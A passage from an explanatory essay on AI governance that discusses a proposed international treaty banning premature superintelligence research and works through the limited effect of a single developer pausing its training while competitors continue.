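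Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing legal bans on the most dangerous research, with several kinds of verification. They think this would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Both plans are more likely to succeed while advanced AI still needs large data centres and suppliers that governments can watch.

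### One developer slowing alone

A developer can slow down without a treaty. Suppose a leading developer postpones training its next model by six weeks to work on security and alignment, while its rivals carry on as before. If the rivals are close behind, this might delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only three days.

The developer would then have to delay its own schedule by two weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by one day. The six-week delay might still be worthwhile if it made the developer's next model safer, or if other developers followed its example. But it would give the rest of the world almost no extra time to prepare.

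How much the developer loses by such a pause depends on how fast its competitors are growing. In six weeks, competitors whose capacity doubles every year would gain about 8 percent on it, while competitors whose capacity doubles every week would gain a factor of 64. A company can accept the smaller loss on its own, but no company or government is likely to accept the larger one unless its rivals also stop and it can check that they have.
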